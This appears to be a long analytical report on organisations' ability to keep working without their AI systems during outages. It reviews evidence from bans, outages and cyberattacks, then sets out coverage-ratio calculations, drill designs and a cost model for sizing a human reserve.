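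Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a larger study of over 36,000 users. They no longer found a general fall, so the 50% figure is not a sound basis for a dependence test. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

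Both papers cover only the first days of the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal through all four weeks of the ban, and found that Italian developers produced 6.4% less code and took up fewer new programming languages. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The two teams studied different countries and periods, and software takes weeks to write, so the longer study is probably the better guide to a long loss of AI.

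The 6.4% fall is an average over all the Italian developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, which was then four months old. If a quarter of the developers used it, and only they were affected, their output would have fallen by about 26% on average. Neither team could tell which developers used it.

People also looked for ways round the ban. Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. Use of the hardest-to-block form of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that developers could still use other AI tools, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. Bonabi and colleagues argue from their own checks that neither workarounds nor switching tools changed their results much. The jump in searches doesn't show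 how many developers regained access, but it does suggest that many people's first response to losing an AI system is to try to get it back. A firm that sees its output recover after two days should therefore check whether staff are working without AI.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from traders who write their own software. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of AI outages since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, across 17 companies that make AI models. The average disruption lasted 3.6 hours, so the failures of 3 September 2026 were fairly ordinary in length. At least one of the 17 companies had a disruption in about 14% of all hours, though many of the disruptions were partial.

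Wu compared the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade digital assets. Some traders run programs that look for price differences between exchanges and trade automatically to profit from them. The ledger records when traders release new programs and when existing ones trade, so Wu could distinguish writing software from running it.

The table shows how many traders released new programs around an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, as a share of the normal number.

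| Day | Traders releasing a new program | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Over the first three days, the total shortfall was about 85% of a normal day's releases. On the last day, traders made up 23% of a normal day's releases, roughly a quarter of what they had missed. Wu attributes the second dip, which came after the AI was back, to programs that the outage had interrupted at an early stage. These figures come from a model that relates releases to hours of disruption. Under the same model, an outage of average length would reduce releases by about 17% on the day it happened.

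The ledger doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu had to rule out other explanations. The same traders kept creating contracts unrelated to trading at close to the normal rate, and accounting for cloud provider failures on the same day did not change the result. The pattern was weaker on a second network, Base, where the number of traders releasing programs fell by 12% two days after an outage, but the hourly count of new programs did not fall during outages. Overall, the evidence is fairly convincing about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

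During outages at AI companies, existing programs that traded on price differences kept trading at 99% of their normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral, another kind of trade, fell by half or more. Wu doesn't explain this drop, since such sales come in bursts when prices move. Whether AI writes software or runs it could matter a great deal for the bank. If AI writes the rules that screen payments but doesn't apply them, the screening continues during an outage, which delays only the next change to the rules.

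The 67% figure is not a reliable measure of how much work people can do without AI. A trader who expects the service back by evening has good reason to wait, which makes people look less capable than they are. A trader who has an account with a second provider can switch to it, which makes people look more capable. The customer-support agents who kept up their speed when their assistant failed had customers waiting, so they could not put off work as a trader could.

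### Four days by choice

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people adjust to a longer and more deliberate loss of access. The study asked frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four working days and keep a diary. The analysis covered ten people, six of them students.

The participants coped partly by doing less work and partly by accepting lower quality. Some put tasks off until the study was over. One stopped polishing emails in English, and another worked overtime after finding out how long it took to search for materials by hand. They often underestimated how long tasks would take, so staff may give managers too low an estimate of how long a manual process takes. Asking colleagues for help felt like a burden, although some who did so found people more helpful than the AI.

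Oh and colleagues did not measure output, and ten volunteers are too few to represent a workforce. The volunteers are also likely to be people who could manage without AI. One said that she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, had the same problem in a larger experiment on developers' productivity. It considered its results unreliable because so many developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. A firm that uses volunteers for a dependence test would probably overestimate its fallback capacity for the same reason.

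### Two failures in November 2026

Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, failed on 12 November 2026. According to Hardy (2026), in *Did AI break the internet this month?*, the outage lasted just under 24 hours, left most users unable to open their mailboxes, and caused problems in at least 74 countries and territories. Microsoft initially said that an upgrade had introduced a hidden fault in its network, which a later change exposed. The company ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes.

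Nobody seems to have measured how much work offices got done that day, but the outage is still useful for setting mobilisation time. If the bank calls in its analysts by email, and the email fails along with the AI, mobilisation could take most of a day instead of two hours. Keeping the analysts' phone numbers on paper would be a cheap precaution.

The next day, the FAA stopped all departures in the United States. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda traces the stop to a router that began flooding other routers in the air traffic control network with data while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so they were not independent. Three days earlier, the FAA had expanded an AI air traffic planning system to the whole country, but officials did not link the failure to it.

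The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and describes the stop as a precaution. Reports differ on how long the stop lasted. Stoddard (2026), in *Nationwide ground stop lifted, but delays will linger*, and Roda both report over four hours, while CBS News reports about five in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*.

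### Cutting demand instead of carrying the load

The FAA reduced controllers' work to a level it considered safe, rather than raising human capacity to handle a normal Friday's flights by hand. A ground stop holds departures while aircraft already in the air land, so within a few hours controllers have far fewer aircraft to manage. Hospitals also reduce their workload when they divert ambulances.

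This kind of fallback is useful to a firm that uses AI because it works within minutes and does not depend on staff remembering how to do the AI's job. But like stopping a service outright, it requires that the work can wait or go elsewhere, as when an airline holds a flight at the gate. A hospital cannot suspend care for the patients on its wards.

The disruption comes afterwards. The stop delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, 2026), and airlines cancelled thousands (Associated Press, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, PBS News, 2026). The FAA expected flights to return to normal by Sunday night, two days later (CBS News, *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night*).

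A delay of about ten times the length of the stop is not surprising. Suppose a service stops for five hours and can then run at 110% of its normal rate. It has five hours of work waiting, and each hour it clears the new work plus a tenth of an hour of the old:

Time to clear the backlog = length of the stop / spare capacity = 5 / 0.1 = 50 hours

With 25% spare capacity, the backlog would take 20 hours to clear, and with none it would never clear. Airlines recover differently because they can cancel flights and their aircraft end up in the wrong cities, but the formula is a reasonable first guess for a queue of payments or applications. The formula assumes that the AI returns. If people are still doing the work by hand, spare capacity is whatever they can do beyond the new work arriving each day, which may well be nothing.

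As in the stress test for lenders, turning work away does not count as covering it. The invented bank could hold back its 4,000 less urgent payments, because they are not part of its minimum service. If it also held back any of the 6,000 urgent ones, it would fail the test.

### How the record misleads

Taken together, companies' own accounts of system failures make manual working look easier than it is, because a company that coped badly has little reason to publicise it. After the NotPetya malware wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk in 2017, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that staff had handled about 80% of normal volume by hand. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, publicised how its plants switched to manual production after a ransomware attack in 2019. These accounts may be accurate, and Maersk's 80% is close to the hospital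 average. The hospital study is more trustworthy, however, because Medicare's records cover the attacked hospitals regardless of how well they coped.

Many of the people in these cases also had the advantage of having done the work by hand before. Most US hospitals adopted electronic records only in the decade or so before the attacks, so many doctors and nurses had trained on paper. When hackers cut off power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, grid operators restored it within hours by switching equipment by hand, because the equipment and the people who knew it were still there. A firm whose staff have only worked with AI cannot assume they would do as well without it. For example, if people who once did a job by hand kept 80% of normal output, newcomers working at 70% of their rate would keep 56%.

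### Starting values for a test

The values below are for a firm with no measurements of its own. The last column is a judgement, which the firm should replace as soon as it has tested its staff. The figure for errors is the weakest, because it assumes that mistakes in an office would rise by about as much as deaths did in hospitals. None of these studies measured mobilisation time directly.

| Quantity | Evidence | Value to start from |
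|---|---|---|
| Share of normal output kept | Hospitals kept 76–83% in the first week; 67% of the normal number of traders released new programs on the day of an eight-hour AI outage | 75%, or 50% in a severe failure |
| Mobilisation time | No direct measurement; Microsoft 365 users lost email for almost a day | The firm's planned time, or one day if email fails too |
| Error or harm | Deaths in hospital rose 34–38% among patients already admitted | A third more errors than normal |
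| Endurance | Hospital volume took up to three weeks to recover; one attack lasted a month | Three weeks, or a month in a severe failure |
| Backlog | The FAA expected two days of disruption after a stop of over four hours; traders made up about a quarter of their missed releases by the third day after an outage | Ten times the length of the stop |

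## Testing the reserve by working without the AI

A firm can replace these starting values with its own by having some of its staff work without the AI. The results go into the coverage ratio, which in full is:

Coverage ratio = (staff × availability × practised rate × skill factor) / minimum service

Staff is the number of people trained to do the work by hand, and availability is the share of them the firm can reach and release from other jobs. The practised rate is how many cases a person in full practice completes in a day. The skill factor reduces that rate to what these people can still manage at acceptable quality.

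### A claims office with 60% coverage

A hypothetical insurance claims office decides 10,000 cases a day with AI. About 4,000 are urgent, and the office has set deciding these as its minimum service. It has 100 trained staff and can reach 80% of them at short notice. Each could decide 40 cases a day when fully practised, but their skill factor has fallen to 0.75.

Capacity: 100 × 0.8 × 40 × 0.75 = 2,400 cases a day

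Coverage ratio: 2,400 / 4,000 = 60%

The office's impact tolerance is a backlog of 10,000 urgent cases. Staff need two days to mobilise, and the office assumes they decide no cases until then, so 8,000 urgent cases are waiting when they start. The backlog then grows by 1,600 a day. It reaches 9,600 on day three, passes the tolerance on day four and stands at 20,800 after ten days. By then, 60,000 less urgent cases are also waiting, and some of those will have become urgent.

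The time until the office breaches its tolerance is:

Mobilisation time + (tolerance − minimum service × mobilisation time) / (minimum service − capacity)

= 2 + (10,000 − 8,000) / 1,600 = 3.25 days

The office would need 4,000 / (0.8 × 40 × 0.75) = 167 staff for full coverage. Even then, about 8,000 cases would stay in the queue until the AI came back, because 167 people could keep up only with new urgent work.

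The table shows the day on which the backlog passes 10,000 for other skill factors and mobilisation times, still with 100 staff.

| Mobilisation time | Skill factor 0.5 | Skill factor 0.75 | Skill factor 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 5 | Day 7 | Day 13 |
| 1 day | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 9 |
| 2 days | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
| 3 days | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Coverage ratio | 40% | 60% | 80% |
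| Staff needed for full coverage | 250 | 167 | 125 |

Cutting mobilisation from two days to one gains the office one day, and so does bringing everyone back into full practice, but doing both gains five days. If mobilisation takes three days, 12,000 cases are waiting before anyone starts, so no number of extra staff can keep the office within its tolerance. Mobilisation can take at most 10,000 / 4,000, or two and a half days.

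The ratio also multiplies four estimates, so small overestimates compound. If the true value of each is 10% lower than the office believes, coverage is 39% instead of 60%. The office therefore needs to measure all four, which usually takes more than one exercise.

### Running the test

The office first writes down which AI fails, for how long, and what fails with it. At least one scenario should remove the second provider too. During the overlapping outages of 3 September, customers moving their work and software retrying failed requests may have put extra load on the services that still worked, according to Info-Tech's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*. The office should also set its tolerance before the test. University of Georgia's *Your plan for the next system outage* reports advice that, if nobody has set a tolerance, technology managers should work out a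 figure themselves and ask the business to confirm or correct it.

Next, the office picks 20 of its 100 staff at random and gives each a day of urgent claims, live or archived, to handle without the AI. It records how many claims they decide, how many they get wrong, how many they pass to somebody else and how long they take to start.

Suppose the 20 staff tested average 30 claims each, with a standard deviation of 8. The average for all 100 staff is then probably between 26.5 and 33.5, which puts coverage between 53% and 67%. That range is wide, but the backlog passes 10,000 on day four at either end of it, so the office doesn't need a larger sample to know it has a problem.

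If the results are good enough, the office extends the test to a whole team for a day and then to the whole reserve for several days. Some problems appear only at this stage. Eighty people may need the old claims software when the office has only thirty licences, or every large payment may need a signature from the same two supervisors. Finally, the office puts the measured values into the backlog calculation and compares the result with its tolerance.

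The office should repeat the test, because the result can change over time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, a simulation study, tracks this with a drift rate, which is the change in unaided performance between two tests divided by the time between them. If the skill factor is 0.75 in January and 0.69 in July, it is falling by 0.01 a month and coverage has dropped from 60% to 55%. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that defence and aerospace organisations report unaided performance alongside the state of their equipment, and the same practice would suit a claims office.

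### Desk exercises, replayed cases and live drills

The office can test its fallback in four ways, and the cheapest tests prove the least. The costs below are invented, but their proportions are probably realistic.

| Exercise | What it can prove | Cost in working days | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | People know who decides, whom to call and which tools would stop | 5 (ten managers for half a day) | Managers assume that the plan works |
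| Replayed cases | Staff can decide claims quickly and accurately without the AI | 20 (twenty staff for a day) | Staff do better in calm conditions than they would in an outage |
| Announced live drill | Staff, software and supervisors can work together for days | 240 (eighty staff for three days) | Mistakes reach customers |
| Unannounced live drill | The office can also reach and assemble people in time | 240, plus the work that staff drop without notice | Mistakes reach customers, and staff may resent the next drill |

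In a desk exercise, participants discuss what would happen. This works well for exposing confusion over authority, such as two managers who each think the other can switch off the model, but it does not measure the practised rate or the skill factor. Public authorities currently favour this kind of exercise. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that finance ministers have approved desk exercises on frontier AI, but these rehearse attacks on banks, not the loss of a bank's own AI.

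Replaying old cases is the best value for most firms. It measures speed and accuracy directly without harming anyone, and the office can reuse the same claims with different staff, but it can't show whether 80 people would turn up.

Firms disagree about whether to announce a live drill. Everywan, a supplier that sets up drills for smaller companies, recommends giving the date, time and scope in writing. It argues that a surprise drill mostly measures how much people panic and erodes the trust needed for the next one. It also recommends actually switching one thing off, and having someone other than the person who wrote the procedure run the drill, because writers fill gaps from memory without noticing. This advice is based on a supplier's experience rather than research, though the point about writers filling gaps is plausible.

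People prepare for an announced drill. They move their leave, reread the manual and clear their desks, so the office overestimates availability and underestimates mobilisation time. To avoid this, the office can measure both separately from the drill. On an ordinary working day, it could ring all 100 people without warning and ask how soon each could start manual work. Each person would spend a few minutes on the call and then return to their usual work. If only 65 could come, coverage would be 49%. The office could then announce the drill in which people actually work without the AI.

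### When the AI protects patients or customers

An insurer can usually correct a wrong decision on a claim, but a hospital may not be able to correct a mistake with a patient. In a drill of 100 colonoscopies without AI, doctors would find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with it, based on the average gain in randomised trials.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that organisations should use simulations, past cases or other low-risk exercises rather than withhold AI during real, high-stakes decisions from people who would normally be entitled to use it. An untested fallback also puts patients at risk, because its first full test will be a real outage. This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't justify testing on live patients when archived scans would provide the same information.

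Removing an AI tool from live care to test how people work without it is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps. In the Norwegian trial, AI did not increase the share of patients in whom experienced doctors found polyps, so removing it probably did those patients little harm. A hospital that runs such a test should still treat it as research, with ethical approval and patients' consent.

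A hospital can often measure how well radiologists work unaided, without removing the AI check, by having them record their own decisions before they see the AI's answers. But radiologists may be less careful when they know a second check is coming, and a steady flow of scans does not reproduce the pressure of an outage.

Simulators can add some of that pressure. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes regular simulator training for clinicians who work with AI. It also describes drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a rare surgical complication, though hospitals tend to run these ad hoc. Nuclear power is stricter. According to Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, US reactor operators take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

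Some questions still need a live drill, such as whether the claims office can keep going for three days without the AI. The office can limit the harm by leaving out the most vulnerable customers and keeping the AI running where staff cannot see it. A named person should be able to give staff access to it again and know in advance when to do so. If 2% of decisions are normally wrong, a drill of 200 claims should produce about four wrong ones. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is reasonable to stop the drill at ten. With the AI still running, the office can catch many of the mistakes before it writes to customers.

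Staff also need protection during these tests. In the Korean study of people who gave up language models for four days, Oh and colleagues told participants they could quit at any time, because working without the models might be stressful.

### Measuring quality as well as speed

Speed is easy to measure, but staff can decide claims faster by reading them less carefully. So the office should set a maximum error rate and use the fastest pace at which staff stay within it. If they can decide 34 claims a day with 6% wrong or 30 with 3% wrong, and the limit is 3%, the skill factor is 30/40, not 34/40.

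To find the error rate, the office needs claims with known answers. Gan and Gan recommend cases that staff have not seen before and that independent experts have already judged. If errors rarely occur naturally, the office can plant some. The office must count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who refuses every claim will catch every bad one.

Gan and Gan combine the two counts in a standard measure of how well people can tell good cases from bad:

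d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad claims that staff refuse, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good claims they refuse. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. Suppose one team refuses 90% of bad claims and 40% of good ones, while another refuses 70% and 5%. The first team's d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and the second's is 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.16. The second team misses more bad claims but is better at telling bad claims from good ones, and it could catch more bad claims by refusing claims a little more readily.

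In Gan and Gan's example, people catch 50% of errors unaided and 91% with an automated checker, with a false-alarm rate of 5% each time. Their d′ is 1.64 without the checker and 2.99 with it. To catch 90% unaided at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.93. A test with 100 bad cases and 100 good ones estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so it can easily distinguish 1.64 from 2.93 but would miss a small loss of skill from one test to the next. Using 400 good cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16.

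Good results with the AI don't predict how well people will do without it. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that choose how much human skill to maintain. The organisation with the best AI checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed. The one with the weakest checker dropped from 86.8% to 75.0%, because it had kept its people in practice. Real organisations may behave differently from simulated ones, but the reasoning is sound. The better the AI is, the less reason a firm has to pay for skills that seem to add nothing.

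During an outage, a firm can also work more slowly to catch more errors. In the example above, if people accept false alarms on 20% of good cases instead of 5%, they catch 79% of errors instead of 50%. Someone then has to recheck the extra flagged cases. If a second check takes the claims office as long as the first, its capacity drops from 2,400 to about 2,100 a day, and its coverage from 60% to about 52%.

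The order of the work matters too. Trattner describes a study in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims, most of them with AI. In a later set of eight claims, people in the AI groups always had AI for the first four and never for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. The drops look like effects of losing the AI, but tiredness or task order could explain part of them. An office that let staff use AI in the morning and removed it in the afternoon would have the same problem. It should instead randomise who works without AI on which batch, and in which order.

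Trattner's protocol has other rules that a firm can adopt:

- Use new cases, so that the test does not measure memory.
- State which other resources staff may use, such as manuals, web search or colleagues.
- Count everyone who was due to take part, including those who drop out.
- Test again after a delay, for example one or two weeks, to see whether the result lasts.

The rule for counting dropouts can change the result a lot. If five of the 20 claims handlers give up and the other 15 average 30 claims, counting the five as zero gives an average of 22.5 claims per person and coverage of 45%. Leaving them out raises coverage to 60%.

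*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no average harm when people answered questions after losing their AI, and the less educated participants kept a modest benefit. But the questions were about the task they had just finished with the AI, so they didn't test how people would handle new cases. Asking claims handlers to explain decisions they had made with the AI would be a similarly weak test of whether they could decide new claims without it.

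Retesting also helps to distinguish lost skill from a temporary loss of motivation, which *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) names as another possible cause of a poor first result. If the office's staff decide 24 claims on the first day and 30 on the third, the office should use 24 in its mobilisation plan and 30 in its skill factor.

### How a test can mislead

Most faults in a test make the reserve look larger than it is. These faults usually leave signs that someone judging the results can look for.

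| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked staff | The people in the test normally work faster than the average for everyone on the list, or the same names appear every year |
| Hidden AI in supporting tools | Output hardly falls, or network records show requests to AI services during the drill |
| Easy cases | Staff make almost no errors, or the drill has fewer long and disputed claims than a normal day |
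| A drill too short to show fatigue | Output or accuracy is still falling when the drill ends |
| The same people counted for several services | Names appear on more than one fallback list |

Managers may pick their best people for the test because they want it to go smoothly. If the 20 people chosen average 36 claims a day and the whole group would average 30, the office will report 72% coverage instead of 60%. Choosing the 20 at random fixes this at no cost.

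AI hidden in other tools is harder to remove than the main model. A claims handler without the main model may still have an AI summary at the top of a web search, an AI tool that reads scanned documents and a fraud score from a supplier. When participants struggled to avoid language models, Oh and colleagues pointed them to browser extensions that blocked the models, including one for Google's AI features. The researchers still had to exclude one of their 11 recruits for not following the rules. The office should list every tool that staff use in the drill and ask each supplier whether it contains AI. It may leave some of these AI tools switched on, but only if they would still work during the failure in the scenario.

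For easy cases, *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests adding tests with harder versions of familiar tasks and tests with an unfamiliar mix of tasks. An office that mostly handles car accidents might use flood claims as the unfamiliar mix. Testing with an unfamiliar mix is especially important if the scenario is silent degradation, because a model often goes wrong when the incoming cases change, and staff would then have to handle the cases they know least.

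Fatigue can make a one-day drill too optimistic even when everyone is honest. Suppose each handler decides 30 claims on the first day of manual work and one fewer every day after that. By the end of day ten of the outage, the backlog is 23,040 instead of 20,800. A three-day drill would reveal the trend. The office could then project it forward, though running a longer drill would be better.

Testing one service at a time doesn't show whether the same staff are counted in the reserve for two services. If 30 of the 100 claims staff are also the reserve for the customer phone lines, and one outage stops the AI in both, only 70 remain for claims and coverage falls to 42%. The firm can find this overlap without a drill by comparing the staff lists for each reserve. It should also test two services at once if they share a provider.

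In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) warn that a team can look well coordinated while every hard case goes to the same specialist. They recommend measuring how long people wait for help. An office could also repeat the drill without the AI while that specialist is on holiday.

### Few published results

Organisations have published very little about deliberately working without AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the Korean diary study and METR's experiment with developers all had people work without AI, but none reliably measures how much of a service people could keep running without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians' unaided performance changes after they use AI. That study was the Polish comparison, in which the cause of the difference is uncertain.

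Some software teams have chosen to work without AI regularly. No AI Fridays, a light-hearted campaign for a weekly day without coding assistants, lists one adopter so far, the software project htmx, and reports no results. The campaign allows automated code reviewers such as Greptile, which use AI. That exception may be sensible for practice, but a dependence test with the same exception would still include AI that could go unnoticed.

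Other organisations may be testing in private. Stanford University's IT department runs a yearly exercise in restoring its computer systems, most recently scheduled for 16 October 2026, and only its own staff can see the results, according to Stanford UIT's *Annual Disaster Recovery Exercise*. The exercise doesn't test working without AI, but organisations that do run such tests may keep the results private for similar reasons, since a weak result could help an attacker or alarm customers.

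None of these sources gives a coverage ratio for any service. A firm could help others by publishing the share of staff it reached, their skill factor and their error rate, without naming the service. Even a few such results would be a better starting point than figures from hospitals under attack.

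## How large the reserve should be and who pays for it

With 100 trained people, the claims office can cover 60% of its urgent work when the AI fails. It would need another 67 to cover all of it. Whether they are worth adding depends on what they cost, how often the AI is likely to fail for long enough to need them, and who loses money when claims go undecided.

### What it costs to keep a person ready

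Suppose each member of staff costs the office £50,000 a year for 200 working days, or £250 a day. The table gives invented yearly costs of keeping one person in the reserve.

| Cost | Someone with other work in the office | Someone kept only for the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £3,500 allowance for being on call | £50,000 |
| Output lost during practice | £4,500 | None |
| Training and testing | £1,500 | £1,500 |
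| Licence for the old claims software | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Total | £12,000 | £54,000 |

The £4,500 assumes that the person spends 24 days a year deciding claims by hand. They decide 30 claims on a practice day, compared with 120 with the AI, so the office loses three-quarters of a normal day's output:

24 × £250 × 0.75 = £4,500

This cost rises as the AI improves. If people could decide 600 claims a day with it, a practice day would reduce output by 570 claims instead of 90. But as long as the office can hire, a lost day costs at most what it would pay someone else to work it, so the yearly cost of practice rises only to 24 × £250 × 0.95, or £5,700. The cost could rise much further for people who are hard to replace, such as senior underwriters, because the work they miss would go undone.

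Better AI has a larger effect on pay costs. If each person's output rises from 120 claims a day to 600, the office needs 17 people instead of 83 to decide its 10,000 daily claims. Some of the other 66 may find different work in the company, but those who don't will cost four and a half times as much, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

The office also has to keep its old software working, which might cost £250,000 a year on top of the licences. This cost is the same whether the reserve has one person or 167, so it affects whether the office should have a reserve but not how large the reserve should be. The FAA had a similar problem with its radio beacons, which need maintenance however few pilots use them.

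### How electricity planners size idle plant

Electricity planners have paid for idle capacity for decades. Demand peaks on a few cold evenings, so some power stations are needed for only a few hours a year. Planners add capacity until the yearly cost of one more unit equals the losses from the shortages it would prevent.

Let C be the yearly cost of one more megawatt (MW) of capacity, V the value of a megawatt-hour (MWh) that customers want and don't get, and H the expected hours of shortage a year. In each of those hours, the extra megawatt supplies one more megawatt-hour. It therefore prevents losses of V × H a year, and is worth building if V × H is more than C. Every addition makes shortages rarer, so H falls until:

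V × H = C

H = C / V

The best number of hours of shortage is above zero, because preventing the last few minutes would take a lot of plant that almost never runs.

The UK Government's *Annex C* (2013) used this formula to set a standard for Great Britain. The cheapest plant to build for occasional use was a simple gas turbine, with an expected cost of £47,180 per MW a year over a 25-year life. The annex valued lost supply at £16,950 per MWh, the figure for a winter weekday at peak time. This came from a survey by the consultancy London Economics, which asked households and small businesses how much compensation they would want for a power cut.

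H = £47,180 / £16,950 = 2.78 hours a year

The government rounded this to three hours, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The formula gives 0.9 hours with cheap plant and the higher value that small businesses put on their supply, and 6.4 hours with expensive plant and the lower value for households. The result also depends on the survey question, because people wanted more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one. Officials used the larger amount. The smaller one would have justified more hours of shortage.

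The value of lost supply has barely changed since then, after adjusting for inflation. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts it at £23,271 per MWh, against £23,575 for the old estimate in 2025 prices. Dividing the 2013 cost of a gas turbine by NERA's figure would give two hours, but most of that change would be due to inflation. A proper revision needs a new cost of capacity in the same year's prices as NERA's figure.

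The government kept the three-hour standard in July 2026 for the next capacity auctions, according to CMS's *Capacity Market reset*. An independent panel that advises the energy department has asked for a review. Its report, DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), notes that both inputs to the formula behind the standard are over ten years old and do not quite match. British rules count an hour as a shortage as soon as the grid operator has to take emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage, and most such hours end without anyone losing power. But the £16,950 is the cost of being cut off. The formula therefore prices many mild hours as if they were blackouts, which makes the standard stricter than it should be.

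Britain also buys more capacity than the standard implies. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, recommended buying 5.0 GW for 2027/28, including 0.4 GW as a "risk premium". The DESNZ panel accepted this for consistency with earlier years. The panel noted that NESO would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for spare capacity. It had no evidence, however, that NESO had substantially exploited its position. A firm that pays for its own reserve instead has an incentive to keep it small.

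### The same rule in the claims office

When the AI is down, one more trained person lets the claims office decide an average of 24 more urgent cases a day. If keeping that person ready costs £12,000 a year, the capacity to decide one more case a day costs £500 a year. Suppose each urgent case left undecided costs the customer and the firm a combined £200.

Break-even shortage = £500 / £200 = 2.5 days a year

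The post is worth paying for if the office expects to be short of people on more than 2.5 days a year. For someone kept only for the reserve, at a cost of £54,000, the threshold is just over 11 days.

Only days when the reserve is working count towards the 2.5. The office takes two days to mobilise, so a 12-day failure gives ten useful days, and one such failure every four years would be just enough. Short outages add nothing, because the AI is back before the reserve starts work. The AI disruptions in Wu's registry lasted 3.6 hours on average, so even a hundred of them a year would not justify a single post in this office. The case for the reserve depends almost entirely on long failures, or on the office having to switch off a model.

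If the office always has 4,000 urgent claims a day, it will be short on every day without the AI unless it has at least 167 people in reserve. Under the rule, it should therefore have either no reserve or a full one. In electricity, the rule gives a more gradual answer because demand and the output of power stations vary. Urgent claims vary too. If they are equally likely to be anywhere from 3,000 to 5,000 on a given day, and we ignore any backlog from the day before, the office should add people until it expects 2.5 days a year on which they can't keep up.

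| Expected days a year without the AI, after mobilisation | Staff worth keeping | Staff worth keeping if the firm bears a quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 139 | 0 |
| 5 | 167 | 0 |
| 20 | 198 | 167 |

For example, if the office expects five days, it stops at 167 people. They can handle 4,000 cases, which is too few on half of those days.

The £200 is probably too simple, since a claim that waits three weeks usually does more harm than one that waits a day. Similarly, NERA found that the value people put on avoiding a power cut depends on its length, its timing and whether they had notice. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the standard value and adds costs that arise only in long interruptions. The claims office could use £100 for a case in the first few days and £400 for one that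 has waited longer than its impact tolerance. This would favour a reserve that could keep working for longer, even if it was slower to mobilise.

### When the firm bears only part of the loss

The last column of the table shows what happens if only £50 of the £200 falls on the firm. The rest falls on customers, who might be waiting for money to mend a roof or replace a car. The firm's own break-even point is then:

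£500 / £50 = 10 days a year

If the office expects five days a year without the AI, one more person costs £12,000 and prevents £24,000 of losses, but only £6,000 of those losses would fall on the firm. A manager who looks only at the firm's accounts will not pay for the post, and one who pays anyway may lose business to a cheaper competitor. This is the argument for requiring or subsidising the post.

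A subsidy would have to cover the missing £6,000 a year for each person. A regulator could instead require a minimum coverage ratio. The firm would then pay first and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. The regulator could also make the firm compensate customers by £150 for each urgent case it fails to decide. The firm would then bear the full £200 and could work out the size of the reserve without the regulator having to know how often the AI fails.

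Compensation only works if managers take long failures seriously before they have seen one, and if the firm can afford to pay. With its present 100 people, the office would have a backlog of 20,800 urgent cases after ten days, which at £150 each comes to £3.1m. A small firm might go bankrupt. For harm that money can't put right, such as a missed cancer, a requirement seems better.

### When nobody knows the odds

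The calculation's accuracy depends on the expected number of useful days, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for long AI failures. Suppose the office has used its AI for three years without a 12-day failure. If such failures came at random once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of going three years without one. The record therefore can't quite rule out a rate of one a year, which would mean ten useful days and a reserve of 188 people. It is also consistent with one a century, which would justify no reserve.

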